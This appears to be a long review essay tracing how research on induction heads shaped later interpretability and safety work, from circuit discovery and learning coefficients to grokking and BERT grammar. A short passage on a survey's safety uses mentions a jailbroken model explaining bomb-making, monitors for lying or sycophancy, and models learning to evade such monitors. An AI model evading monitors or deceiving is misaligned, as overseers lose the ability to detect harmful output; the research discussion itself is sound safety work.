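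This may be the clearest case of the induction circuit changing what safety researchers did, but it rests on Shlegeris's recollection alone, and he says he speaks only for himself. He also says the group got mediocre results when it applied the method to a second circuit.

In the published dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one speaker cites induction heads as evidence that a model is not simply a mess inside, while admitting that models also seem very messy in many ways. Induction heads are an illustration here, and the speaker's argument would hold with a different example.

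### Induction heads doing a different job

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), a group that overlapped with the causal scrubbing team, described the second circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is *Mary*, the indirect object. A simple rule produces it: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

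The researchers traced the model's computation back from its output. Using a method they call path patching, they replaced what one head passes to another with what it would have passed for a sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how much the model's preference for *Mary* over *John* fell. They identified 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect at the second *John* that the name has occurred before. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where a final group copies the name that appeared only once.

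Two of the heads that detect the repetition are induction heads. At the second *John*, they attend to *went*, the word after the first *John*. Wang and colleagues confirmed that these were induction heads with the 2022 test on repeated random tokens, and found two previous-token heads that feed into them. An induction head in this position would ordinarily predict *went*, which doesn't help the model find *Mary*. The later heads instead seem to use its output as a pointer to where *John* first appeared.

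As evidence for the pointer, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the induction heads, and of two other heads that detect repeated names, with output from sentences with different position information. This reduced the model's preference for *Mary* by at least 88% as much as replacing the output of the heads that carry the signal onward. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, the drop was less than 8% as large. Because they swapped both kinds of head together, the result doesn't show how much the induction heads contribute alone. They also did not work out how the heads encode the position, and left out a check of the weights for lack of time.

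Their study uses the induction circuit directly, but only for part of its explanation. Without the work on induction heads, path patching would still have found two heads that attend to *went*, but the researchers would have had to work out from scratch how those heads locate it. The study does not depend on the phase change. It complicates the use of induction scores, since a head that passes the test on random tokens may be doing something other than copying in a real sentence.

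The 26 heads alone reach 87% of the full model's preference for the right name, but the explanation has gaps. When the researchers removed all the heads that copy the name, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads then copied it instead. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and for some sets the difference was almost as large as the model's whole preference. Two heads in the circuit reduce the preference for the right name. Chan and colleagues cite these heads as a reason to distrust a high score in their own test, since an explanation that leaves out such heads can seem better than it is.

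Wang and colleagues then used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name, *John*, 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

The indirect-object circuit has since become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task on GPT-2 small, partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with. Using such a well-known circuit also has a drawback. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including its induction heads, and wrongly credits it to Anthropic. If an AI interpretability assistant can recite the answer from its training data,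 its success on this circuit is weak evidence that it could find a new one.

A later paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, divides induction heads into those that copy single tokens and those that copy whole words. To tell the two apart, the researchers insert a head's output into a new text. If only the next token of a copied word becomes more likely, the head is copying tokens. If the token after that also becomes more likely, the head is probably carrying the whole word. They then test the heads on a task that requires copying a word's meaning, which is close to what the 2022 study's translation head seemed to do. This research uses the circuit directly, since it subdivides a class of heads that earlier work had defined.

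### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, which is too slow for large models. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that circuit researchers kept following the same steps. The researchers chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided how finely to divide the model, and then cut connections until only the important ones remained. Conmy and colleagues automated this last step.

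Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the model's output. At each connection, it replaces the information passing through with what would have passed through for a prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour. If G is the full model, H is the part that remains so far, and H′ is H with one more connection cut, the algorithm makes the cut permanent when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reduced model's predictions are from the full model's, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

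The main result comes from a task in which GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Induction is one of the six test tasks, with prompts such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which the model should complete with "ley". It is the only task for which Conmy and colleagues list no complete circuit from earlier work, so they could not use it in their main comparison, which scores the algorithm against known circuits. The lack of a complete version of such a well-known circuit fits the causal scrubbing results, in which the simple version recovered only a third of the gap.

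Conmy and colleagues' algorithm and its main result would be the same without induction. They did more than mention the induction circuit, but their use of it is closest to an illustration.

ACDC's results also depend on its settings. On two artificial tasks, it performed poorly with replacement prompts but recovered the right circuits perfectly when the researchers set the cut connections to zero. Chan and colleagues had argued against zeroing, so the best way to remove part of a model may depend on the model.

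Newer methods look for circuits among features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that ideally each stand for one idea. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that replaces a model's MLP blocks with an approximation built from features, then graphs how the features influence one another for a single prompt. As Barez and colleagues explain, the method holds the attention patterns fixed. The graph can therefore show that information moved from one position to another, but not why a head attended where it did, which is most of what needs explaining about an induction head.

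Barez and colleagues cite work on attention by Kamath and colleagues (2025), among others, for the view that induction heads are part of larger circuits of features spread across layers. The causal scrubbing results also suggest this, since most of the improvement there came from letting more of the first layer contribute.

### A teaching case, and the safety uses of circuits

Barez and colleagues discuss induction heads in three chapters of their survey, using the sequence A B C A B as the example each time. In the chapter on features, they describe how researchers have broken down the outputs of attention layers into features and found families of features that match what induction heads do. In the chapter on circuits, they explain the previous-token head and the induction head as a pair. In the chapter on training, they show that the ability arrived abruptly, which cannot be seen by studying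 only the finished model.

The first two case studies use induction heads as an example, and the same lessons could be drawn from another well-understood circuit. The case study on training uses the 2022 finding directly, because its argument depends on the smeared-key experiment.

The circuits chapter makes the induction circuit look neater than it is. Barez and colleagues describe it as sufficient for induction in the two-layer model. Just before this, they name causal scrubbing as a popular way to validate an explanation, but their case study doesn't give the result of applying it to this circuit. They do warn that circuits typically explain only 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

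Their survey also matches safety applications to promising methods. They list circuit discovery for two of the six applications, which are monitoring a model in use for signs of lying or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and checking whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation that produced its answer. For auditing a model before release, they instead list behavioural tests, probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) and automated auditing systems.

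In their hypothetical example of circuit monitoring, somebody has tricked a model into explaining how to make a bomb. A second model inspects the circuit behind each token, detects features for explosives activating features for a chemical ingredient, and stops the output. They name substantial obstacles to this approach. A monitor would have millions of features to choose from, would sometimes flag innocent reasoning, and might teach the model to evade detection. They also warn that a team could examine 30% of a model's computation, find no circuit for deception, and wrongly conclude that none exists.

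None of these applications uses induction heads. The connection is indirect, through methods that researchers developed or tested partly on them.

### Circuits or training

All the circuit studies in this line of research analyzed models that were already trained. They support the view that safety researchers used the induction circuit as a benchmark far more often than they followed a circuit through training, which was the other half of the 2022 method.

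Many of the best studies of induction heads since 2022 follow the heads through training, including the clamping experiments, the equation that predicts when the heads form, and the HAPAX models. A safety agenda called developmental interpretability also grew from studying how networks change as they learn. To keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, Barez and colleagues recommend filtering its training data, intervening during training, and tracking the model as it learns.

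Barez and colleagues also trace one safety method, gradient routing, back to the smeared-key experiment. In gradient routing, developers control which weights training can change when the model learns about a chosen subject. The model then stores that ability in a known region, which the developers can later switch off. Barez and colleagues call the smeared key the antecedent for this kind of method because it showed that a change to the architecture can control whether and when a mechanism forms. They do not show that the inventors of gradient routing got the idea from that experiment, and the method would work just as well if induction heads did not exist, so on this evidence the finding was at most a motivation.

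The view therefore holds for people who build tools to explain finished models, but not for research on induction heads as a whole. The split may exist partly because anyone can download GPT-2 small and look for a circuit in it, while studying how a model develops requires checkpoints from its training, which Barez and colleagues say are still hard to get.

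## Developmental interpretability: a safety agenda that began from the finding

In July 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden proposed studying how a model's parts form during training, instead of waiting to analyse the finished model. They called this developmental interpretability, after developmental biology, which explains an animal's body by following its growth from an embryo. Their two main motivating examples were the 2022 study of induction heads and an Anthropic study of how small networks store more features than they have dimensions. Later that year, the agenda became a core programme of Timaeus, a new AI safety research organisation with a grant of $142,000.

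### A bet on sudden changes

The four founders' working hypothesis was that a network learns enough in sudden steps, though not everything, for researchers to organise interpretability around those steps. They expected these steps to be easy to find, because large-scale measurements of the network jump when one happens. They also expected the same steps to recur from model to model, much as every mouse has the same organs.

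The safety aim followed from this. If researchers could spot a change when it happened, they could tell the people testing a model when and where to look. In the best case, developers could step in before a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive had formed, or abandon the training run. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an overview of the field, gives much the same aim and estimates that the field has the equivalent of 10 to 50 people working full time.

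To detect such changes, the founders turned to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights and revises these probabilities as more data comes in. Watanabe showed that the probability of a region of similar settings depends mainly on a quantity called its free energy:

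F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the loss at the best setting in the region, and λ measures how complex the solution there is. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so a simpler solution is more probable when data is scarce, and a more accurate one becomes more probable as n grows.

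The switch can be very sharp. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.49 and a complexity of 20. If the smaller terms cancel, 8,000 examples favour A by about 19,000 to 1, and 10,000 examples favour B by about 2,700 to 1. In singular learning theory, this kind of switch is called a phase transition.

Ordinary training doesn't work this way, since it moves a single setting of the weights toward lower loss. The founders acknowledged this, comparing a training run to a single particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. But they conjectured that most of the changes in training that researchers had been calling phase transitions are transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the shape of the loss governs both processes.

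### The local learning coefficient

The complexity λ is the local learning coefficient. Its definition starts from a trained setting of the weights, w*, and the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. If V(ε) is the volume of that set, then as ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. (Some losses add a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε.) A solution with a high coefficient is one where the set of good settings shrinks quickly as the standard rises, so the weights have to be just right.

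With one weight, the volume is the width of an interval. The table gives that width for four possible losses, each with its minimum at w = 0, counting only values of w between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width shrinks by a factor of | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.020 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1/4 |
| 0 (the weight does nothing) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

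The standard became 100 times stricter, so the shrinkage in each row is a factor of 100^λ. The first two rows have the same coefficient although one valley is much steeper, so the coefficient does not measure steepness. When a loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their contributions to the coefficient add up. The coefficient is therefore something like half the number of weights the solution uses, with a partly used weight counting for less.

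Nobody can compute this volume for a real network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the estimator

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

They draw the samples with probability proportional to exp(−nβℓ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), where ℓ is the loss and w* is the trained weights. The product nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and γ sets how strongly it stays near w*. The estimate is lower when more of the weight settings near w* have low loss.

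For the loss w² with no pull towards w* (γ = 0), the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is also 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct value. With nβ = 22 and γ = 100, close to the values Hoogland and colleagues describe for their language model, the estimate is 0.15 for w² and 0.49 for 100w². The estimate can therefore change when only the steepness of the loss has changed. The theory also defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is rarely at one. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimates were reliable during training, and say that their own are stable if the pull is strong enough.

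### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues tested the idea on two small transformers. The first was a language model with about 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks, the kind of architecture in which Anthropic had found induction heads. They trained it for 50,000 steps on web text and other documents, estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints, and marked a boundary wherever its curve over training briefly flattened. Then they looked for changes inside the model that matched the stages between the boundaries.

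| Stage | Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the position of each token and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened, and the coefficient fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the in-context learning score improved |
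| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The induction circuit forms over two stages, with previous-token heads appearing before induction heads. Its development began earlier than the table shows, during LM2, when the heads that would later make up the circuit started to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream. The researchers could not yet measure any effect on the model's outputs or on where the heads attended.

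The second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, did linear regression. Each input was a series of examples in which y was a weighted sum of some x values plus noise. The weighting changed from one input to the next, so the model had to work it out from the examples to predict the next y. Copying does not help with this task, so the task shows whether the coefficient can detect other kinds of change.

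The curve again had five stages. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. From then to step 320,000, the coefficient fell substantially, while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers before the output, went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the coefficient's fall, because the output stops depending on many other weights.

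Simpler statistics of the loss's curvature did not show clear stage boundaries in the regression model, and similar stages appeared when the researchers repeated the training from other random starting points. Both facts suggest that the coefficient measures something real. The stages match the model's internal changes less closely. Previous-token attention begins to rise in LM2 and continues through LM4, so the boundaries don't neatly separate one development from the next. With only five long stages, most changes would fall inside one of them anyway.

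Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the coefficient roughly coincide with changes in the model, and they call for further work to establish a causal link. Their original title used the causal word "drives", which the 2025 journal version replaced with "and".

The language-model half of this study uses the 2022 finding directly, since the researchers could not have interpreted LM3 and LM4 without knowing about the induction circuit. But they could have computed the coefficient's curve without that knowledge. This is the coefficient's main attraction for safety, because most progress measures require researchers to know the circuit in advance.

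### Following the circuit head by head

George Wang, one of the same researchers, and his colleagues then estimated the coefficient for each attention head in the same language model. Barez and colleagues describe the results in their survey. Heads that did the same job had similar curves over training. Heads with high coefficients had mostly memorised common sequences of tokens, some with gaps, while heads with low coefficients followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. The researchers had not known about the memorising circuit, and they did not need to specify what kind of head they were looking for, as they would with a prefix-matching test. Barez and colleagues warn that these estimates take a lot of computation and that researchers have so far made them only on toy models.

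In a second line of work, *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called susceptibility to relate each head to each token. The researchers let one head's weights vary slightly around their trained values and note which variations raise the model's overall loss. If the same variations also make a particular token harder to predict, the head was probably helping to predict it, and its susceptibility for that token is negative. If they make the token easier to predict, the head was hindering the prediction, and the susceptibility is positive. A model with 16 heads therefore has 16 susceptibilities for each token in its context.

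They plotted the tokens on a flat map that puts tokens with similar numbers close together, and repeated the plot at four points in training. The map looks like a long, thin snake because over 95% of the variation lies in one direction, along which all the heads help or oppose a token together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 the snake grew thicker, as tokens that completed a repeated pair moved to one side and word endings to the other. The induction circuit shows up in this second direction, across the snake's width. The previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token, all in the first layer, contribute most to it. Second-layer heads mostly contribute with the opposite sign, and the induction heads contribute the least among them. The same pattern appeared in three more models trained from different starting points.

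The map also had a feature that the researchers had not expected. Spaces that followed long runs of other spaces formed a fin on the snake's body, which suggests that the model learns to count spaces. The researchers can't fully explain how it does so, and they say that the fin's prominence probably depends on how their tokeniser splits up spaces. The fin is still a modest example of what the founders had hoped for, a structure that researchers found by following training without knowing what to look for.

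Wang and colleagues compared several measures of when the induction circuit forms. Prefix matching and the in-context learning score change mostly in LM4, after step 8,500. The link between the previous-token heads and the induction heads, and the heads' susceptibilities for repeated pairs, start to increase at around step 2,000, though slowly at first. Tracking these earlier changes would therefore have given several thousand steps of warning, but it is hard to know in advance which quantity to track, and the researchers already knew which heads would end up in the circuit.

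### Choosing the training data to shape the circuit

Susceptibilities can also run in the other direction. If a table of them, χ, tells researchers how a small change in the training data shifts the model's internal measurements, they can work backwards from the shift they want to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write this as

Δh = χ⁺ Δμ

Here Δμ is the wanted shift, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table (the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square), and Δh is the smallest reweighting of the training data that should achieve that shift. For the induction circuit, this means giving more or less weight in the loss to tokens that complete a repeated pair, because the second main pattern in the table links those tokens with the circuit's heads.

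Wang and Murfet measured the tokens with the original 3-million-parameter model, then trained 16 new models from scratch, four each with the selected tokens given zero, normal, double or quadruple weight. The models with zero weight formed almost no induction heads. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made the heads form earlier and match prefixes more strongly. Models with normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with quadruple weight often had three. The paper's conclusion says that the suppressed circuit failed to form "entirely", which is slightly stronger than the results it reports.

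The HAPAX experiment did something similar at about the same time in much larger models, by ignoring the loss on tokens of this kind. Şahin and colleagues point out that they suppressed copying to learn about few-shot learning, whereas Wang and Murfet wanted to control how a circuit forms. The HAPAX rule also takes much less computation, because it needs no susceptibilities and no previously trained model. It is probably enough for induction heads alone, because people already know what text produces them.

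Wang and Murfet's second experiment is a better argument for their method. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data fitted two rules equally well. One rule checks the nesting, and the other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data left out strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((". Of 100 models trained on the original data, most learned the counting rule, and average accuracy on those strings was 31%.

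The researchers then used susceptibilities to find training strings that raised the coefficient of one solution more than the other's. When they added strings that would be properly nested except for extra closing brackets at the end, all 100 new models learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%. When they added strings designed to make counting harder, accuracy rose to about 50%, but these strings unexpectedly lowered the coefficient for nesting instead of raising the one for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that this may be because the theory describes very small changes to the data, and theirs were not small.

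This experiment is closer to the safety problem than the one on induction heads, because the researchers shifted which of two kinds of model they got even though no test on data like the training set could have told the two apart. But they knew both solutions beforehand and had trained models of each kind to measure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The goal is a model that does worse on an easy set of comparisons and better on a hard one. That study does not involve induction heads, so only its tools connect it to the 2022 finding.

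### Objections and replies

When Timaeus launched, one commenter doubted that anyone had shown phase transitions, in the physicist's sense, outside toy networks. Induction heads do seem to produce an S-shaped loss curve, the commenter wrote, but probably because several components must all work before any of them helps, not because the minimum of some energy function has moved. The later clamping experiments strengthened this objection by tracing the sudden drop in loss to subcircuits that develop smoothly on their own.

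A member of the group replied that there are two kinds of transition. In one, the training run leaves a plateau. In the other, Bayesian probability switches from one region to another, as in the example with solutions A and B. A transition of the second kind may underlie one of the first. The main condition is that the later solution should have a higher local learning coefficient than the earlier one, which researchers can check by estimating both coefficients. The group had done this for a toy model, but the member conceded that nobody had yet established such transitions in larger networks.

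By that test, the results on induction heads are mixed. The coefficient fell during LM3, while the previous-token heads were strengthening. If a later solution is both more accurate and simpler, Bayesian learning favors it at any amount of data, so the preference never switches. LM3 therefore looks more like a run taking time to find a better solution, which is closer to the commenter's account. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their picture of learning describes rises in the coefficient, and they call the falls an open theoretical problem. The estimates are too rough for LM3 to settle the matter.

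Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought the agenda was one of the most interesting in the field but raised a different objection. She thought that, whether or not phase transitions are important, singular learning theory might explain how a network generalises to inputs unlike its training data, and that this should be the central focus. The bracket experiment suggests that the group has moved some way towards her position, since it concerns which of two solutions a network generalises with and involves no sudden change.

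Another commenter argued that the founders had understated their case. Between sudden changes, a model develops slowly, and people watching it can see where its behaviour is heading. Extrapolation fails at a sudden change, so safety researchers most need to detect these moments. This seems the best reason for the agenda's focus, and it holds even if a model learns most things gradually, just as few-shot accuracy rose gradually in the Pythia models. But it assumes that people are measuring the gradual abilities, since an ability that nobody tests for can grow slowly and still come as a surprise.

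The founders thought the strongest criticism was that nobody knew how common these transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment. Pressed on this, one of the group cited induction heads as convincing evidence of a transition at the large end of a range of sizes. The group expected to find the large ones first. The same person added that the agenda could fail if there were nothing between these and very small transitions, and all the ones that matter for safety were small. The 2022 finding therefore supported the agenda as well as motivating it. The experiments would stand without it, but the working hypothesis would lose its best example from a real language model.

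The computation required makes the problem of small transitions worse. Estimating the coefficient for the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor, though a version with fewer samples took about two hours per training run on Google's specialised chips. That model is about a thousandth the size of the larger HAPAX model, which is small by current standards.

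The work on induction heads has also detected changes only after the fact. Hoogland and colleagues found their boundaries by smoothing a whole curve and looking for places where it flattened, and a flat stretch can be recognized as a boundary only after the curve starts changing again. They identified the early signs in LM2 by looking back at heads whose later role they knew. Wang and Murfet did change the outcome of training, but they planned new runs using measurements from a finished model and fixed the weights on the tokens from the start. They say the full promise of their method lies in adjusting the data while a model trains, which they leave to future work.

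## Sudden changes tracked inside networks: grokking, grammar and emergent misalignment

As with induction heads, researchers have detected other changes inside networks only after the fact. They have followed a small network that suddenly learns arithmetic, a language model that suddenly handles grammar, and chat models that become broadly harmful after narrow training. All of this work came after the 2022 study and involved some of the same people, but very little of it depends on induction heads.

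### A network that learns to add

Olsson and colleagues compared their phase change to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside a network while it groks. Neel Nanda had been a lead contributor to the 2022 study, and his co-author Tom Lieberum had written one of the replications published with it.

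The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons, to do addition that wraps round at 113, as a clock wraps round at 12. The answer to 50 + 70 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, about 3,800 pairs, and applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its accuracy on those pairs then rose to nearly 100%.

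The researchers worked out the method from the finished network. It treats each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations:

1. The network turns *a* into the sine and cosine of w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It does the same with *b*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
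3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights add a multiple of cos w(a + b − c) to its logit. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

A single frequency would separate right and wrong answers poorly. For 50 + 70 at frequency 14, the right answer, 7, scores 1, and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 7 totals 5 and 15 totals 1.4.

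The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The numbers in the network's embedding, the table that turns each input into a vector, formed waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with one frequency. When the researchers replaced the network's logits with a weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Both losses are so small that the improvement hardly matters, but it suggests that computation outside this algorithm contributed little to the network's performance. The standard account of induction heads did much worse under causal scrubbing.

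### Progress that test accuracy hides

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was in place at each point in training. They called such quantities progress measures. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study by Barak and colleagues on networks learning to tell whether the number of ones in a few hidden positions is odd or even. Barak's group derived its measure mainly from theory, while Nanda's group found its own by reverse-engineering a network.

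To compute the restricted and excluded losses, the researchers split the network's logits, taken over all possible inputs, into waves. For the restricted loss, they keep only a constant and the waves that the algorithm uses at the five key frequencies, which shows how well the network would do if it relied only on the circuit. For the excluded loss, they remove the key frequencies and calculate the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers are spread thinly over all the waves, so the excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit.

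| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit had therefore been growing for about 8,000 epochs before test accuracy jumped. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers because the circuit could produce the same answers with smaller weights. Networks trained without weight decay or another suitable penalty never grokked. When the researchers raised the modulus from 113 to 401, which gave the network about 48,000 training pairs, it learned the general method immediately, without grokking.

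Nobody could have used the eight thousand epochs of warning at the time, because computing the restricted loss requires the five key frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. Other networks settled on different frequencies. Of five networks trained with modulus 109, no two used the same set; one used 6, 7, 22 and 25, and another used 8, 14, 29, 32 and 41. Somebody who already knew the algorithm could perhaps watch all the frequencies and see which ones were growing. The researchers also tracked a measure that doesn't depend on particular frequencies, a score for how concentrated the weights are in a few waves, but it rose sharply during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping.

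Nanda and colleagues acknowledge they can't predict when the jump will come. They hope researchers will find measures that don't depend on the task, perhaps by testing candidates on many small, well-understood models. The local learning coefficient is one candidate.

Barez and colleagues describe later work that explains grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which differ in how efficiently they use the network's weights. This theory correctly predicted two new effects: ungrokking, where a network that has generalised goes back to memorising, and semi-grokking, where it generalises late and only partly. But these predictions concern small networks on tasks that people already understood. Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to language models, which train on far more data and make far fewer passes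 over it.

### Induction heads can grok too

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues describe training a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences of random tokens in which one stretch occurs twice. When they trained it on new sequences at every step, training and test loss dropped sharply together as induction heads formed. When they trained it on only 512 sequences, it showed grokking, memorising the sequences first, with test loss dropping much later.

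The researchers concluded that grokking needs an ability that forms suddenly, limited data, and a penalty that favours simpler solutions. On this view, the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw is more basic than grokking, which is the same kind of change temporarily hidden by memorisation.

They also trained a model on five-digit addition. Its average loss fell in a series of small drops because it learned the digits of the answer one at a time. Each digit improved suddenly, but the improvements overlapped, so they were invisible in the average. This illustrates Nanda's suggestion that a language model's average loss can hide many sudden changes.

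The researchers also used the repeated-token task to consider how a circuit with two interdependent parts starts to form. In random text, a previous-token head is useless until an induction head reads from it. Nanda and colleagues guessed that an induction head can benefit slightly from an earlier head that attends evenly to everything, because that head's output contains a trace of the right token. Muşat and colleagues' later proof relies on such a trace.

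Nanda and colleagues write that their work "draws heavily" on the techniques and framework of Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers. They also cite the 2022 study as an example of using a small model's circuit to understand a larger one. But their main result does not depend on the discovery of induction heads. Motivation is the closest grade for the finding's influence, though they took their approach from the Anthropic papers and their question from earlier research on grokking. Only the repeated-token experiment uses the finding directly.

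They also followed training for a different reason than Olsson and colleagues did. On AXRP, Nanda said that he had put his effort into understanding the finished network, and that explaining its training then took almost no extra work. He saw understanding a single checkpoint as the core of the field.

### Grammar, and the attention that comes first

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) followed a sudden change in BERT, a 12-layer masked language model, as it trained on real text. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, in this study 15% of them, and can use the text on both sides of a gap.

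Earlier researchers had found that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for instance, one head might link *nests* to *ugly* and another might link it to *builds*. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they picked the head best at finding each type of grammatical partner and counted how often those heads were right across 1,000 newspaper articles. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model has to rate "These patients do respect themselves" above "These patients do respect himself", for example, so guessing would score 50%.

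In all three training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure spiked early in that drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply after the spike, while the loss was still falling. The internal structure therefore came before the ability, but by at most about 10,000 steps in a run that Chen and colleagues analysed for 300,000. The changes remained abrupt when they used scores that vary continuously instead of counting right and wrong answers.

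To find out whether the structure mattered, they added a term to the loss that penalises or rewards it:

L = (ordinary loss) + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here γ is the strongest attention any head places between two grammatically linked words, summed over all such pairs. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Attention structure | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
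|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Neither sudden change clearly appeared in models that had the structure suppressed throughout. Their average BLiMP score was 7 points behind the ordinary model's at 100,000 steps and 13 points behind at 300,000, though the later scores have standard errors of about 5 points. For these models, Barez and colleagues understate the effect when they say that suppression delays the ability. Chen and colleagues are more accurate in saying that it prevents complex grammatical ability from emerging, although even a score of 62% is better than guessing.

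After a brief suppression, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and when the suppression lasted long enough, the spike disappeared.

Like the smeared-key experiment, this one may change more than its target. Grammatical partners are often close together, so a penalty on attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. The models trained with the penalty did attend less to nearby words and seemed to rely more on distant context. Chen and colleagues accept that grammatical ability could come from something closely associated with the structure rather than from the structure itself.

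Among 25 finished, public BERT models that differed only in their random starting points, scores for the structure were also uncorrelated with grammatical ability. Encouraging the structure throughout training didn't significantly improve grammar either, and it made the loss much worse. The structure's appearance was a sign that grammatical ability was about to emerge, but its strength was a poor measure of that ability.

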